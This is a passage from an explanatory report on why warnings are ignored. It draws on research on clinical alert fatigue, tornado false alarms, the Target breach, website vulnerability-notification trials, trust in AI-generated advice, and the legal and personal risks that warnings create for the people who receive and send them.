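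The results also show that the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new version's likelihood ratio was about 15, three times the ratio at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. Staff may therefore trust a better detector no more than the old one if it is used to detect a rarer hazard.

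In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new alerts saved lives.

Newer sources of alerts cause similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices and classes the effects as mainly negative in 30. In some hospitals, staff switched the alarms off.

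### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so if false alarms make people stop listening, the effect should show up in tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analyzed deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found more casualties in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They also concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by issuing warnings more or less readily, because the benefit of missing fewer tornadoes would be offset by the harm from more false alarms, and vice versa.

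Casualty figures do not show what people did when they heard a warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 804 people, taken within a month of severe weather, which found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 for "never" to 10 for "very frequent", almost two-thirds rated them 1 or 2, and these ratings did not correlate with the true rate once the researchers allowed for other factors. People may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or the counties may differ in some way the survey did not measure.

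Other research has found little or no effect. Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not change people's behaviour. When Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. However, nearly nine in ten warnings were false in the average respondent's county, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the survey included few people used to reliable warnings.

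Writers even disagree about what a single experiment showed. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a program that sometimes raised false alarms. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, calls the work the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite it against that claim, because reducing the false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. The two descriptions can both be true if false alarms do lower compliance but a small reduction in them is not enough to restore it.

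False alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings, but less than forecasters have feared. One likely reason is that households receive few warnings. The counties in Lim and colleagues' survey had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, whereas a clinician at the New York health centres would have received more alerts than that on an ordinary working day. Another is that people don't necessarily blame the forecaster. Many of Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought a warning could be justified even if no tornado came, and Lim and colleagues found that false alarms mostly left people relieved and grateful. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism.

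People may be less forgiving of a false alarm caused by a faulty siren than of one caused by a storm that changed course. In Carnation, Washington, where the emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told the magazine Nautilus that if she heard it again, she would wait and try to find out whether it was real.

### The alerts at Target

In September 2013 an outside assessor certified that the American retailer Target met card companies' security standard for shops. Target had also begun installing a $1.6 million system from the security firm FireEye to detect malicious software. On 30 November, hackers already inside Target's network installed a program to carry stolen card numbers out, and FireEye's system sent an alert. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing about it, according to Bloomberg Businessweek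 (2014).

More alerts followed on 2 December, the day the hackers began transferring data out of Target's network. Target found the intrusion only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. By then the hackers had taken 40 million card numbers. They also stole personal details of up to 70 million customers.

People often cite Target's 2013 data breach as a case of alert fatigue, and it may have been one. Two security experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* thought the company probably received hundreds of similar alerts a day. The alert about the breach also had a generic label, "malware.binary", which gave staff little reason to single it out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) likewise suggests that staff could have taken the alert for a false positive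 if the system raised alarms frequently.

But these were guesses, and there are other explanations. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the alerts carried FireEye's highest grade of urgency, that the security centre's manager had left in October, and that staff may still have been sceptical of a system they had recently finished testing. According to Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014), Target said its team evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, somebody considered the warning and misjudged it. To tell overload from distrust or a simple mistake, we would need to know how many other alerts of the same grade the team received that week and how many were false.

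Whatever the cause, Target could have checked the warnings against those from its antivirus software, which had independently flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server around Thanksgiving.

FireEye's system could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off. The two experts said most customers do this because the system sometimes mistakes ordinary data for an attack and can halt a company's email and web traffic. False alarms weakened the response even before staff tired of them, by making automatic action so risky that every alert had to wait for a person.

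When Bloomberg Businessweek asked about the missed alerts, Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, began his reply by citing the company's September certification. That assessment could not have covered a program that hackers installed in November.

### Ranking alerts and removing them

The best-known evidence for ranking alerts comes from a 2009 study by Marilyn Paterno and colleagues, who compared two teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One displayed every alert the same way. The other sorted them into three tiers. Its doctors could not proceed past the most serious alerts, had to give a reason for overriding the middle tier, and saw the least serious only as notes that did not interrupt them. Across more than 71,000 alerts, doctors accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most serious interactions, the figures were 100% and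 34%.

The 100% reflects the software's design, since doctors had no other choice. The middle tier is a fairer test because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts, and acceptance still differed, at 29% against 10%. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the hospitals.

Labeling an alert serious may achieve little by itself. The alerts at Target had the top grade, and it made no difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. Paterno's tiers probably worked because they also changed what doctors had to do and stopped minor alerts from interrupting them.

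An organization can also stop sending its least useful alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after irrelevant alerts were removed, and their figures suggest that sending fewer reminders could increase the total number clinicians accept. If each additional reminder per visit makes clinicians 30% less likely to accept any given one, a clinician who gets five per visit will accept about 18% fewer in total than one who gets three. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove.

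Removing alerts will also remove some true ones, so someone has to know which kinds have been worthless. Machine learning could help by hiding alerts similar to those each doctor has dismissed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this has proved feasible in single-site studies. The danger is that the software also learns from mistaken dismissals. If a doctor has been wrongly dismissing warnings about blood pressure, the software will hide the next one.

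### When more reports mean fewer repairs

Even people who take every report seriously can investigate only as many as they have time for. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* describes how a company that encourages staff to report more problems can end up completing fewer repairs than before, because the extra reports lead to more investigations and corrective work than people can cope with. Staff then see that reporting achieves nothing and report less, which can leave the company worse off than if it had never asked for more reports.

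Suppose a safety team has 40 hours a week. It needs one hour to read and assess a report and ten hours to fix a real hazard. If it receives ten reports a week and three describe real hazards, reading takes ten hours and leaves enough time to fix all three. The company then runs a campaign that brings in 30 reports a week, of which five describe real hazards. Reading now takes 30 hours, so the team can fix only one hazard a week instead of three, even though the campaign has uncovered two more.

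The team would do better to read a random half of the reports, 15 in all, and throw the rest away unread. On average, it would find two or three real hazards and have 25 hours to fix them. That is still slightly worse than before the campaign, and the team would be discarding true warnings. Volunteers who maintain free software have faced much the same choice since people began sending them reports written by AI.

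Faster sorting helps, but it doesn't free enough time to fix every hazard. If senders supplied enough evidence for the team to assess each report in 20 minutes, it could read all 30 in ten hours and again fix three hazards a week. It would need another 20 hours to fix all five.

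## How the sender and the wording change the response

How long a warning takes to assess depends largely on how it is written, and who sent it affects whether anyone takes it seriously. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades by giving people advice in laboratories. More recently, computer scientists have sent real warnings to thousands of website owners and checked who fixed the problem.

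### How far people move toward advice

In a judge–advisor experiment, a participant known as the judge makes an estimate, such as the year of a historical event. The judge then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers measure how much the advice mattered by the share of the distance that the judge moved toward it:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

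Suppose a manager with a certificate puts the chance that her wall panels are dangerous at 0%. A tenant tells her it is 50%, and she revises her estimate to 15%. She has moved 15 of the 50 points toward the tenant's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the tenant and 1 if she had adopted the tenant's figure.

People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice at 0.39, where 0.5 would mean weighting both opinions equally. In many of these experiments, people were no better informed than their advisers and would have been more accurate if they had split the difference. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger suggested in 2000 that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, a sender who gives reasons should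 be more persuasive than one who gives only a conclusion.

The average is also misleading. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that many judges ignore a piece of advice completely, while others average it with their own view or switch to it. For warnings, ignoring the advice completely is the main problem, because even a small weight can justify a cheap check. The manager's estimate of 15% is below the 20% that would justify closing the site, but far above the 0.25% that would justify a burn test. Even if she gave the tenant's view a weight of only 0.01, her estimate would be 0.5%, which is still enough to order the test. An organization that refuses a cheap check has therefore either given the warning almost no weight or never compared the risk with the cost of the check.

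Two things reduce the weight a recipient gives an unsolicited warning: it contradicts what they already think, and they didn't ask for it. Yaniv (2004) found that people discount advice more heavily the further it is from their own view, and a warning that contradicts a certificate is about as far away as advice can be. Most judge–advisor experiments give everyone advice automatically, so they provide little evidence about the effect of asking, but Gibbons, Sniezek and Dalal reported at a 2003 conference that people made more use of advice they had explicitly requested. In experiments with consumers, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) found that when an unsolicited recommendation contradicted what people already thought of a product, some of them reacted against it and became more likely to choose the opposite.

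The backlash may be weaker in organizations than among shoppers who resent being told what to buy, because a manager can have a legal duty to tenants. It could also be stronger, because a manager may have defended the certificate in front of colleagues.

### The deaf effect

Research on failing software projects is closer to the manager's situation, because the person who hears the bad news has already committed money and reputation. Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases where that person receives a report that the project is in trouble and continues anyway.

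In a laboratory experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), participants read about a troubled project, received a report of bad news and decided whether to continue. The researchers varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Participants were more willing to heed a credible reporter and one whose job included reporting problems.

Neither a tenant nor an AI system that nobody consulted has an official role in assessing wall panels. Either could try sending the warning through someone who has one, such as a fire engineer or the body that issued the certificate, but this adds another step at which the warning can get lost.

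In an experiment by Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), decision-makers received bad news about a project from an internal auditor whom they saw as either a collaborative partner or an opponent. They found the same message more relevant when it came from a partner, and were less inclined to continue the project.

Both experiments used written scenarios, in which nobody's career or budget was at stake. Opponents may exaggerate, so some wariness is reasonable, but they also have the strongest motive to look for a flaw. The environmental groups that were right about Oroville's hillside were opposing the dam's owner in a licensing dispute, and a recipient who listens only to partners will miss warnings like theirs.

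### When the sender is an AI

Research on computer-generated advice first seemed to show that people distrust it, and then that they prefer it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

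In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse among people who had not seen the algorithm err. Participants guessed how heavy a person in a photograph was, and then all received the same advice. They gave it an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. The preference shrank when people had to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than members of the public did, and their answers were less accurate as a result.

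The two papers are compatible. People may at first favour a computer over a stranger, then lose faith in it once they see it fail, and they may discount it if they consider themselves experts. The recipient of an AI-generated warning is often an expert who has already received several bad ones.

With modern chatbots, it isn't clear that labeling a message as AI-written makes much difference. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy. An AI wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from an AI, told others that it came from a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the source. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how far people shifted their opinions or how accurate they thought the message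 was.

Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) gave more than 2,000 people the same answers to health questions. Those who thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and in one of the two studies they were also less willing to follow them. But in an experiment by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025), 300 people read answers from doctors and from an AI without knowing which was which. They could not reliably tell them apart, and they rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. Fluent writing can make bad advice look as good as a doctor's when readers don't know it came from an AI.

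Most of the evidence on how qualified people respond when an AI contradicts them comes from doctors using AI as an assistant, who sometimes reject correct advice and sometimes accept wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Doctors who could consult a chatbot scored 85% on diagnostic cases when its advice was sound, but 73% when the researchers had planted errors in its advice on half the cases.

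Other doctors have trusted AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. Using the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. AI has improved a lot since then, so ignoring it would now do more harm.

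The order in which people receive opinions may explain part of the difference. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record their own view before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People therefore seem most likely to over-trust an AI when they are inexperienced and see its answer before forming their own, and to under-trust it when they are experts who have already made up their minds or have watched it make mistakes.

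A recipient with a certificate already has an answer from a qualified human, so it will probably give too little weight to an AI-generated warning that contradicts that answer. This is an inference, because the doctors were using a tool they had been given for the job, and none of the experiments involved an AI writing to an organization uninvited.

### Warnings to website owners

Website owners are good subjects for experiments on unsolicited warnings. Researchers can find thousands of sites with the same fault, randomly assign the owners to receive different warnings or none, and check remotely who has fixed the problem.

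For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues emailed thousands of network operators from an address at the University of California, Berkeley. They warned about industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls with gaps, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. Some operators received a few sentences, some received the same sentences with a link to more information, and some received a full explanation with suggested fixes. For another set of networks, the researchers asked computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to security problems, to pass the warnings on.

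Sending the full explanation directly to the operator worked best. It roughly tripled repairs for the control systems and more than doubled them for the firewalls, but at most 18% of operators fixed anything within two weeks. The shorter emails did a little worse, although this could be chance. Warnings sent through the US response team had no detectable effect, and the researchers suspect the team never forwarded them. Nothing worked for the servers used in flooding attacks, whose operators had probably heard about the problem many times. Writing in the recipient's language backfired, at least in German and Dutch. Some people suspected a scam because they expected an American university to write in English.

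Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tried something similar in January and February 2016 with 44,790 websites. Most ran versions of the publishing software WordPress with known flaws that an update would fix. Another 925 were popular sites with flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported to the owners. Saarland University in Germany sent the emails, which named the flaw and linked to a detailed report. One group of emails went to standard addresses such as "webmaster", one to the registered owner of the site's name, one to the company hosting the site, and one to response teams and similar bodies.

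Two years later, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues reported testing different versions of the email on more than 24,000 sites. The sites either ran flawed WordPress software or had accidentally exposed their source code, which can contain passwords. Some emails were plain text and others had a logo. One version carried a digital signature that proved who had sent it. Another was a friendly note that left out the details and asked who handled security.

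The most successful trial was a German one, reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). The researchers looked for sites that used Google Analytics to study their visitors without the setting that shortens each visitor's internet address before Google stores it. A German court had ruled that leaving this setting off broke privacy law. Of the 4,754 sites in the trial, the researchers left 606 in a control group. They wrote to the owners of the others by email or letter, from a computer science group, a university law group or a private citizen. Each message described the problem as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the law, or as a breach that could lead to a fine.

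| Trial | Problem | Measured after | Fixed without a warning | Fixed with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Firewall gaps and exposed control systems | 2 weeks | About 7% | At most 18% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | WordPress flaws | 1 month | 23% | 25–27% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaws unknown to the owner | 1 month | 2% | 9–17% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | WordPress flaws | 6 weeks | 14% | 16–18% |
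| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed source code | 6 weeks | 13% | 20–26% |
| Maass and colleagues | Missing privacy setting | 2 months | 9% | 34–76% |

A quarter of the warned WordPress owners in the 2016 trial fixed their sites, but nearly as many in the unwarned control group did too, usually because they were updating the software anyway.

### Why most owners did nothing

Most of the 2016 warnings failed before anyone could judge them. Of the 35,832 reports that Stock and colleagues made available, recipients opened only 2,064, or 5.8%. In the group contacted through standard addresses, half of the WordPress sites had no working address. Among the intermediaries, the five largest hosting companies were responsible for 2,082 of the sites and did not open a single report. One hosting provider threatened to sue the university. When a recipient opened a report, the chance of a repair rose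 to about 40%.

The 2018 trial tracked some of its emails with an image that loaded when the recipient opened the message. Among the owners of sites with exposed source code, at least 32% opened the email. Of those, 26% viewed the report, and 74% of those who viewed it fixed the problem. By these figures, only about 6% of the owners did all three. The emails also named the problem, and 24% of owners who opened the email but never viewed the report fixed it, well above the 13% in the control group. The short description in the email was therefore probably enough for some of them. Spam filters also seem to have blocked a large share of the emails, since recipients whose mail went through Google were about a quarter as likely to load the image as those with most other providers.

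People who did see the email often doubted it. In a survey after the trial, owners told Stock and colleagues that they had not heard of Saarland University, that the link made them suspect a scam, or that earlier "warnings" had turned out to be sales pitches. One person "had to google you to know it was not phishing". The digital signature did not help, presumably because it proves who sent an email but not whether the sender can be trusted.

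The survey is weak evidence about the majority, since nearly all the answers came from people who had fixed the problem. The evidence on links is mixed. After the 2016 trial, the researchers emailed owners in the control group the whole report instead of a link to it, and WordPress owners in this group repaired fewer sites than those who had received the link. The longer email contained several other links, which may have triggered more spam filters.

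Telephone calls and letters did slightly better but took far more work. The team spent about 60 hours contacting 364 owners who had not reacted to the emails. Among owners of exposed source code, five of the 20 they telephoned opened the report, as did seven of the 30 they sent a letter. None of the 48 they emailed again did, even though the researchers had looked up each address by hand. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details at scale as an unsolved problem.

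### What the German letters did differently

Maass and colleagues got far better results, partly because of what they wrote. Before any reminders went out, 50% of owners had fixed the setting if the message mentioned a fine, 43% if it mentioned only the law, and 30% if it mentioned only visitors' privacy. The channel mattered less, with 44% of owners responding to a letter and 34% to an email. The sender mattered least. The law group persuaded 45% of owners, the private citizen, who had no title, 40%, and the university computer scientists 39%, and the gap between the last two could easily be chance.

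The wording cannot explain everything, though. The least effective combination, an email from computer scientists about privacy, was much like the emails in the other trials, yet 34% of the sites in that group had been fixed by the end, compared with 9% in the control group. The researchers had looked up every address by hand, which was easier because German law requires most websites to publish the owner's contact details. They had also chosen a problem that they could detect with certainty and that owners could fix easily. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, blame the disappointing results of earlier campaigns on the difficulty of reaching the right people and then giving them a reason to act, both of which the German trial managed to do.

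Each message also mentioned a free online tool that would examine any website and report whether the setting was on. Almost half of the owners seem to have used it, and of the sites that owners tested and then fixed, half were fixed within about two hours of the first test. However, every warned owner received the link, so the trial cannot show how many would have acted without it. An earlier trial that Maass and colleagues cite found only a small effect from such a tool. The messages described the German tool as unaffiliated with the senders, but the researchers who ran the trial also ran the tool.

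It seems possible to point out a legal duty and still come across as helpful, so the legal wording need not contradict the deaf-effect research. A letter about fines sounds like something an opponent would send, but these letters made no demands, and the senders answered questions and helped with repairs. Of the 764 recipients who got in touch, 260 thanked the senders and 19 complained. A few of those who complained threatened legal action or tried to bill the university for their time.

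A more serious drawback of threatening wording is that a mention of fines could just as easily frighten people into acting on a false warning. Practically all the warnings in these trials were true, so a higher response was always an improvement. Maass and colleagues give the example of copyright notices, which have led companies to remove lawful material because of the financial risk of ignoring them. If frightening letters made the manager in the wall-panel example close all 34 certified sites that tenants wrote about, she would waste $30 million on the 30 sound ones, whereas testing all 34 would cost $340,000. A good check is better than a threat because it leads to action mainly where the hazard is real.

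### The ransomware warning pilot

A government agency can avoid some of these problems because recipients have heard of it. In January 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a pilot to find organizations with security flaws that are commonly exploited by ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment. CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* explains that regional staff telephone or email the owner of the vulnerable device. They give its manufacturer, model and internet address, and explain how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it. Recipients can confirm that the person contacting them is genuine, according to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023).

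CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and in 852 cases (49%) the owner fixed the flaw, protected the device in another way or took it offline, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. That rate is higher than in any of the university email trials except the German one. But the figures include no control group, and some of the owners would have acted anyway, as 23% of unwarned WordPress owners did within a month in 2016. CISA also chose flaws that criminals were known to exploit, which gives owners a stronger reason to act. We therefore can't tell from the pilot how much the agency's name contributed.

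The best results from a famous sender can't be attributed to its fame alone. Stock and colleagues mention a study in which Google told website owners that hackers had taken over their sites, and about 80% cleaned them up. Google was also warning visitors away from those sites, so the owners were losing traffic until they acted.

### Rewriting a warning about scaffold netting

Suppose a resident is worried about the netting around her building and writes this to the management company:

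> The netting on our building is EXTREMELY dangerous and everybody knows it. Your certificates are worthless. People are going to die and it will be your fault. Do something NOW.

She may well be right, but the company cannot tell which netting she means or why she thinks it will burn. The easiest reply is to send her the certificate. A better version might read:

> The contractor replaced the netting on floors 5 to 9 on the north side of Block C on 14 August, after the storm. The fire test report in the lobby is dated 10 January, so it cannot cover the new netting. On 20 August a piece of the new netting came loose and landed on my balcony. I held a lighter to one corner over the sink, and it kept burning after I took the lighter away, until I put it out with water. I have kept the rest, and you can collect it. I am certain about the dates. I think the new netting more likely than not has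 no fire retardant, but I have tried only one piece. The safety rules for building sites require this netting to resist fire. Could someone cut a piece from each of the five floors and send them to an approved laboratory? If all five pass, I was probably wrong, and I will tell the neighbours so. I live in flat 7B, and your office has my number.

Good evidence supports only some of these changes. The closest evidence for the statement of confidence comes from an experiment with mock jurors by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007). Jurors initially found a confident witness more credible. But once they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake, they trusted the one who had been less sure about the point she got wrong. The resident should therefore lose less credibility if the netting turns out to be treated, because she claimed certainty only about the dates.

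| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Names the netting and the floors | Full explanations did slightly better than short ones for Li and colleagues, but this could be chance |
| Explains why the certificate does not apply | Untested, though it gives the recipient the sender's reasons, which Yaniv and Kleinberger think people lack |
| Puts the evidence in the message, with no links | Recipients told Stock and colleagues that they distrusted links, but sending WordPress owners the whole report in 2016 did not help |
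| Gives a separate level of confidence for each claim | The mock jurors, but untested for warnings |
| Proposes a deciding check | Nearly half of the owners used the checking tool that Maass and colleagues offered, but its effect on repairs is unknown |
| Mentions the legal duty | The best-supported change, since legal wording clearly raised repairs in the German trial |
| Drops the accusations | The experiment on partners and opponents, which used an auditor and a software project |
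| Gives a contact the company can verify | Recipients asked for this and CISA provides it, but no trial here measured its effect |

The resident asks for five samples because she suspects that all the new netting is untreated, and five pieces are plenty to test that. But five good results would not show that the building is safe, because if one roll in ten were bad, five random pieces would all come from good rolls 59% of the time. The company should take more samples before it tells anyone the building is safe.

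If an AI had written the letter, it could not honestly claim to have held a lighter to the netting. It might instead have compared the date on a photograph of the certificate with the contractor's delivery records. In that case, it should include both documents and say how it got them, so that the company could confirm the gap between the dates in a few minutes without deciding how far to trust the AI.

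## What recipients risk by listening and what happens to people who warn

A resident who sends a company a clear, checkable letter also creates a record that can hurt the company. If the netting later burns, her lawyer will ask who read the letter, when, and what they did next. The manager therefore has reason both to act on the letter and to wish nobody had sent it. The sender takes risks too, particularly if she works for the company.

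### How a letter changes the recipient's position

A certificate protects its holder even when it is wrong. If certified wall panels burn and no one had warned the landlord about them, the landlord can say it relied on a qualified laboratory and try to shift some of the blame and cost to that laboratory. A tenant's letter warning about the panels weakens this defence. Courts generally treat a defendant who knew of a danger more harshly than one who didn't, and in much of the United States a jury can add punitive damages for consciously disregarding it.

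| What the company's file holds after a fire | The company's best argument | The tenants' best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | It relied on a qualified assessor | It should have looked more closely |
| A certificate and a warning | The certificate answered the warning | It knew of the doubt and did nothing |
| A certificate, a warning and a check that the panels passed | It took the warning seriously and tested it | The check was too weak |
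| A certificate, a warning and a check that the panels failed | Almost none | It knew |

Once the letter has arrived, checking is usually the safer course, but a company may do better if the letter never arrives. In the earlier example, tenants write about 34 of 1,000 certified sites, and four of those 34 are hazardous. Suppose the company bears $500,000 of each $5 million fire if it knew nothing, but $3 million if it had ignored a warning. If it receives the letters, it tests all 34 sites and closes the four that fail, which costs about $5.5 million including its share of the fires that nobody warned about. If it has no address for complaints and never hears of any, it bears $500,000 for each of the six or so fires, or $3.2 million in total. Not listening saves the company more than $2 million but raises total losses, including the tenants', from about $17 million to $32 million.

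Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the legal advantage of not knowing about a risk, but companies still try to keep awkward words out of their files. General Motors took years to recall cars with ignition switches that could cut out while people were driving, a fault later linked to 124 deaths. In 2014 the US road-safety regulator published a 2008 GM training presentation that advised staff against writing words such as "defect". Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

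### The duty of Boeing's directors

American company law gives directors one reason to find out about risks. In Delaware, where Boeing and many other large companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. They can breach this duty by never setting up a system to report those risks to the board, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring the "red flags" it reports.

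Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors over the billions of dollars Boeing then lost, and a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case go ahead. In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) was deciding only whether the shareholders had a case to argue. The facts in the opinion come from their complaint and Boeing's documents, and were never tested at trial.

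According to that account, employees had complained formally about the aircraft's safety before the first crash. Boeing had also found in its own analysis that it would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. None of this reached the board. In July 2018 the aircraft testing department wrote to executives about schedule pressure and eroding safety margins. A manager passed the letter to the chief engineer but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits.

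The directors' lawyers argued that the board had overseen safety by following the aircraft's progress through Federal Aviation Administration certification. Zurn was not persuaded, because meeting a regulator's requirements does not show that directors have done their own job. The board had followed certification to keep track of production and revenue. After the first crash, the chief executive waited about a week before emailing the directors, and told them the fleet was safe. Their first call about the crash was optional, and in February 2019, weeks before the second crash, they decided to delay their own investigation.

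Boeing had to give the shareholders more than 630,000 pages of records before they sued. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, note that where minutes did not mention safety, the court concluded that the directors had not discussed it. The lack of a record therefore did not protect the directors. Weinstein and colleagues advise boards to follow up signs of trouble with a central risk "from whatever source", and to make sure employees' complaints reach the board. On that advice, directors should look into a credible warning about their main product even if an AI wrote it.

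The legal pressure to listen is still weak. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were neglecting their duty, and the court called such claims extremely hard to bring. The duty covers only a company's most important risks, and shareholders sue only after a large loss. Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The case may discourage frank emails. Days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and described how another company where he had been a director began its meetings with product safety. Zurn used his emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing, so his sensible suggestion helped the people suing him.

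### How often employees are right and what it costs them

Reports from employees are right far more often than most of the alarms in earlier sections. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organizations, publishes a yearly substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports found to be at least partly true. For 2024 it was about 46%, based on more than two million reports. Over the years, around half of named reports have been substantiated, compared with between a third and two-fifths of anonymous ones. Named reporters may be more careful, and investigators can also ask them follow-up questions.

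These figures exclude people who never reported, and the organization that a report is about usually decides whether it is substantiated. When inspectors at Wang Fuk Court saw nobody smoking, they closed the complaint as "not justified". Many hotline reports also concern colleagues' behavior at work, which an employee can judge better than whether a certified dam will hold.

Companies that receive more internal reports seem to have less legal trouble later. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million NAVEX reports from US public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less to settle them. This is an association, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break the law less often. The sample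 also excludes warnings from outsiders and companies without a hotline. Still, the results don't support the main fear that keeps companies from recording complaints, which is that more records lead to more lawsuits.

The people who warn often fare worse. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employers had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their jobs.

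That 82% figure covers a few dozen people at most, all of whom exposed a fraud big enough to make news. It leaves out employees who quietly persuaded a manager to correct the accounts and those who lost their jobs over a fraud that never came out. In later work, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

Surveys cover more ordinary cases, but their results vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so the results probably depend heavily on what people count as retaliation and who answers the survey.

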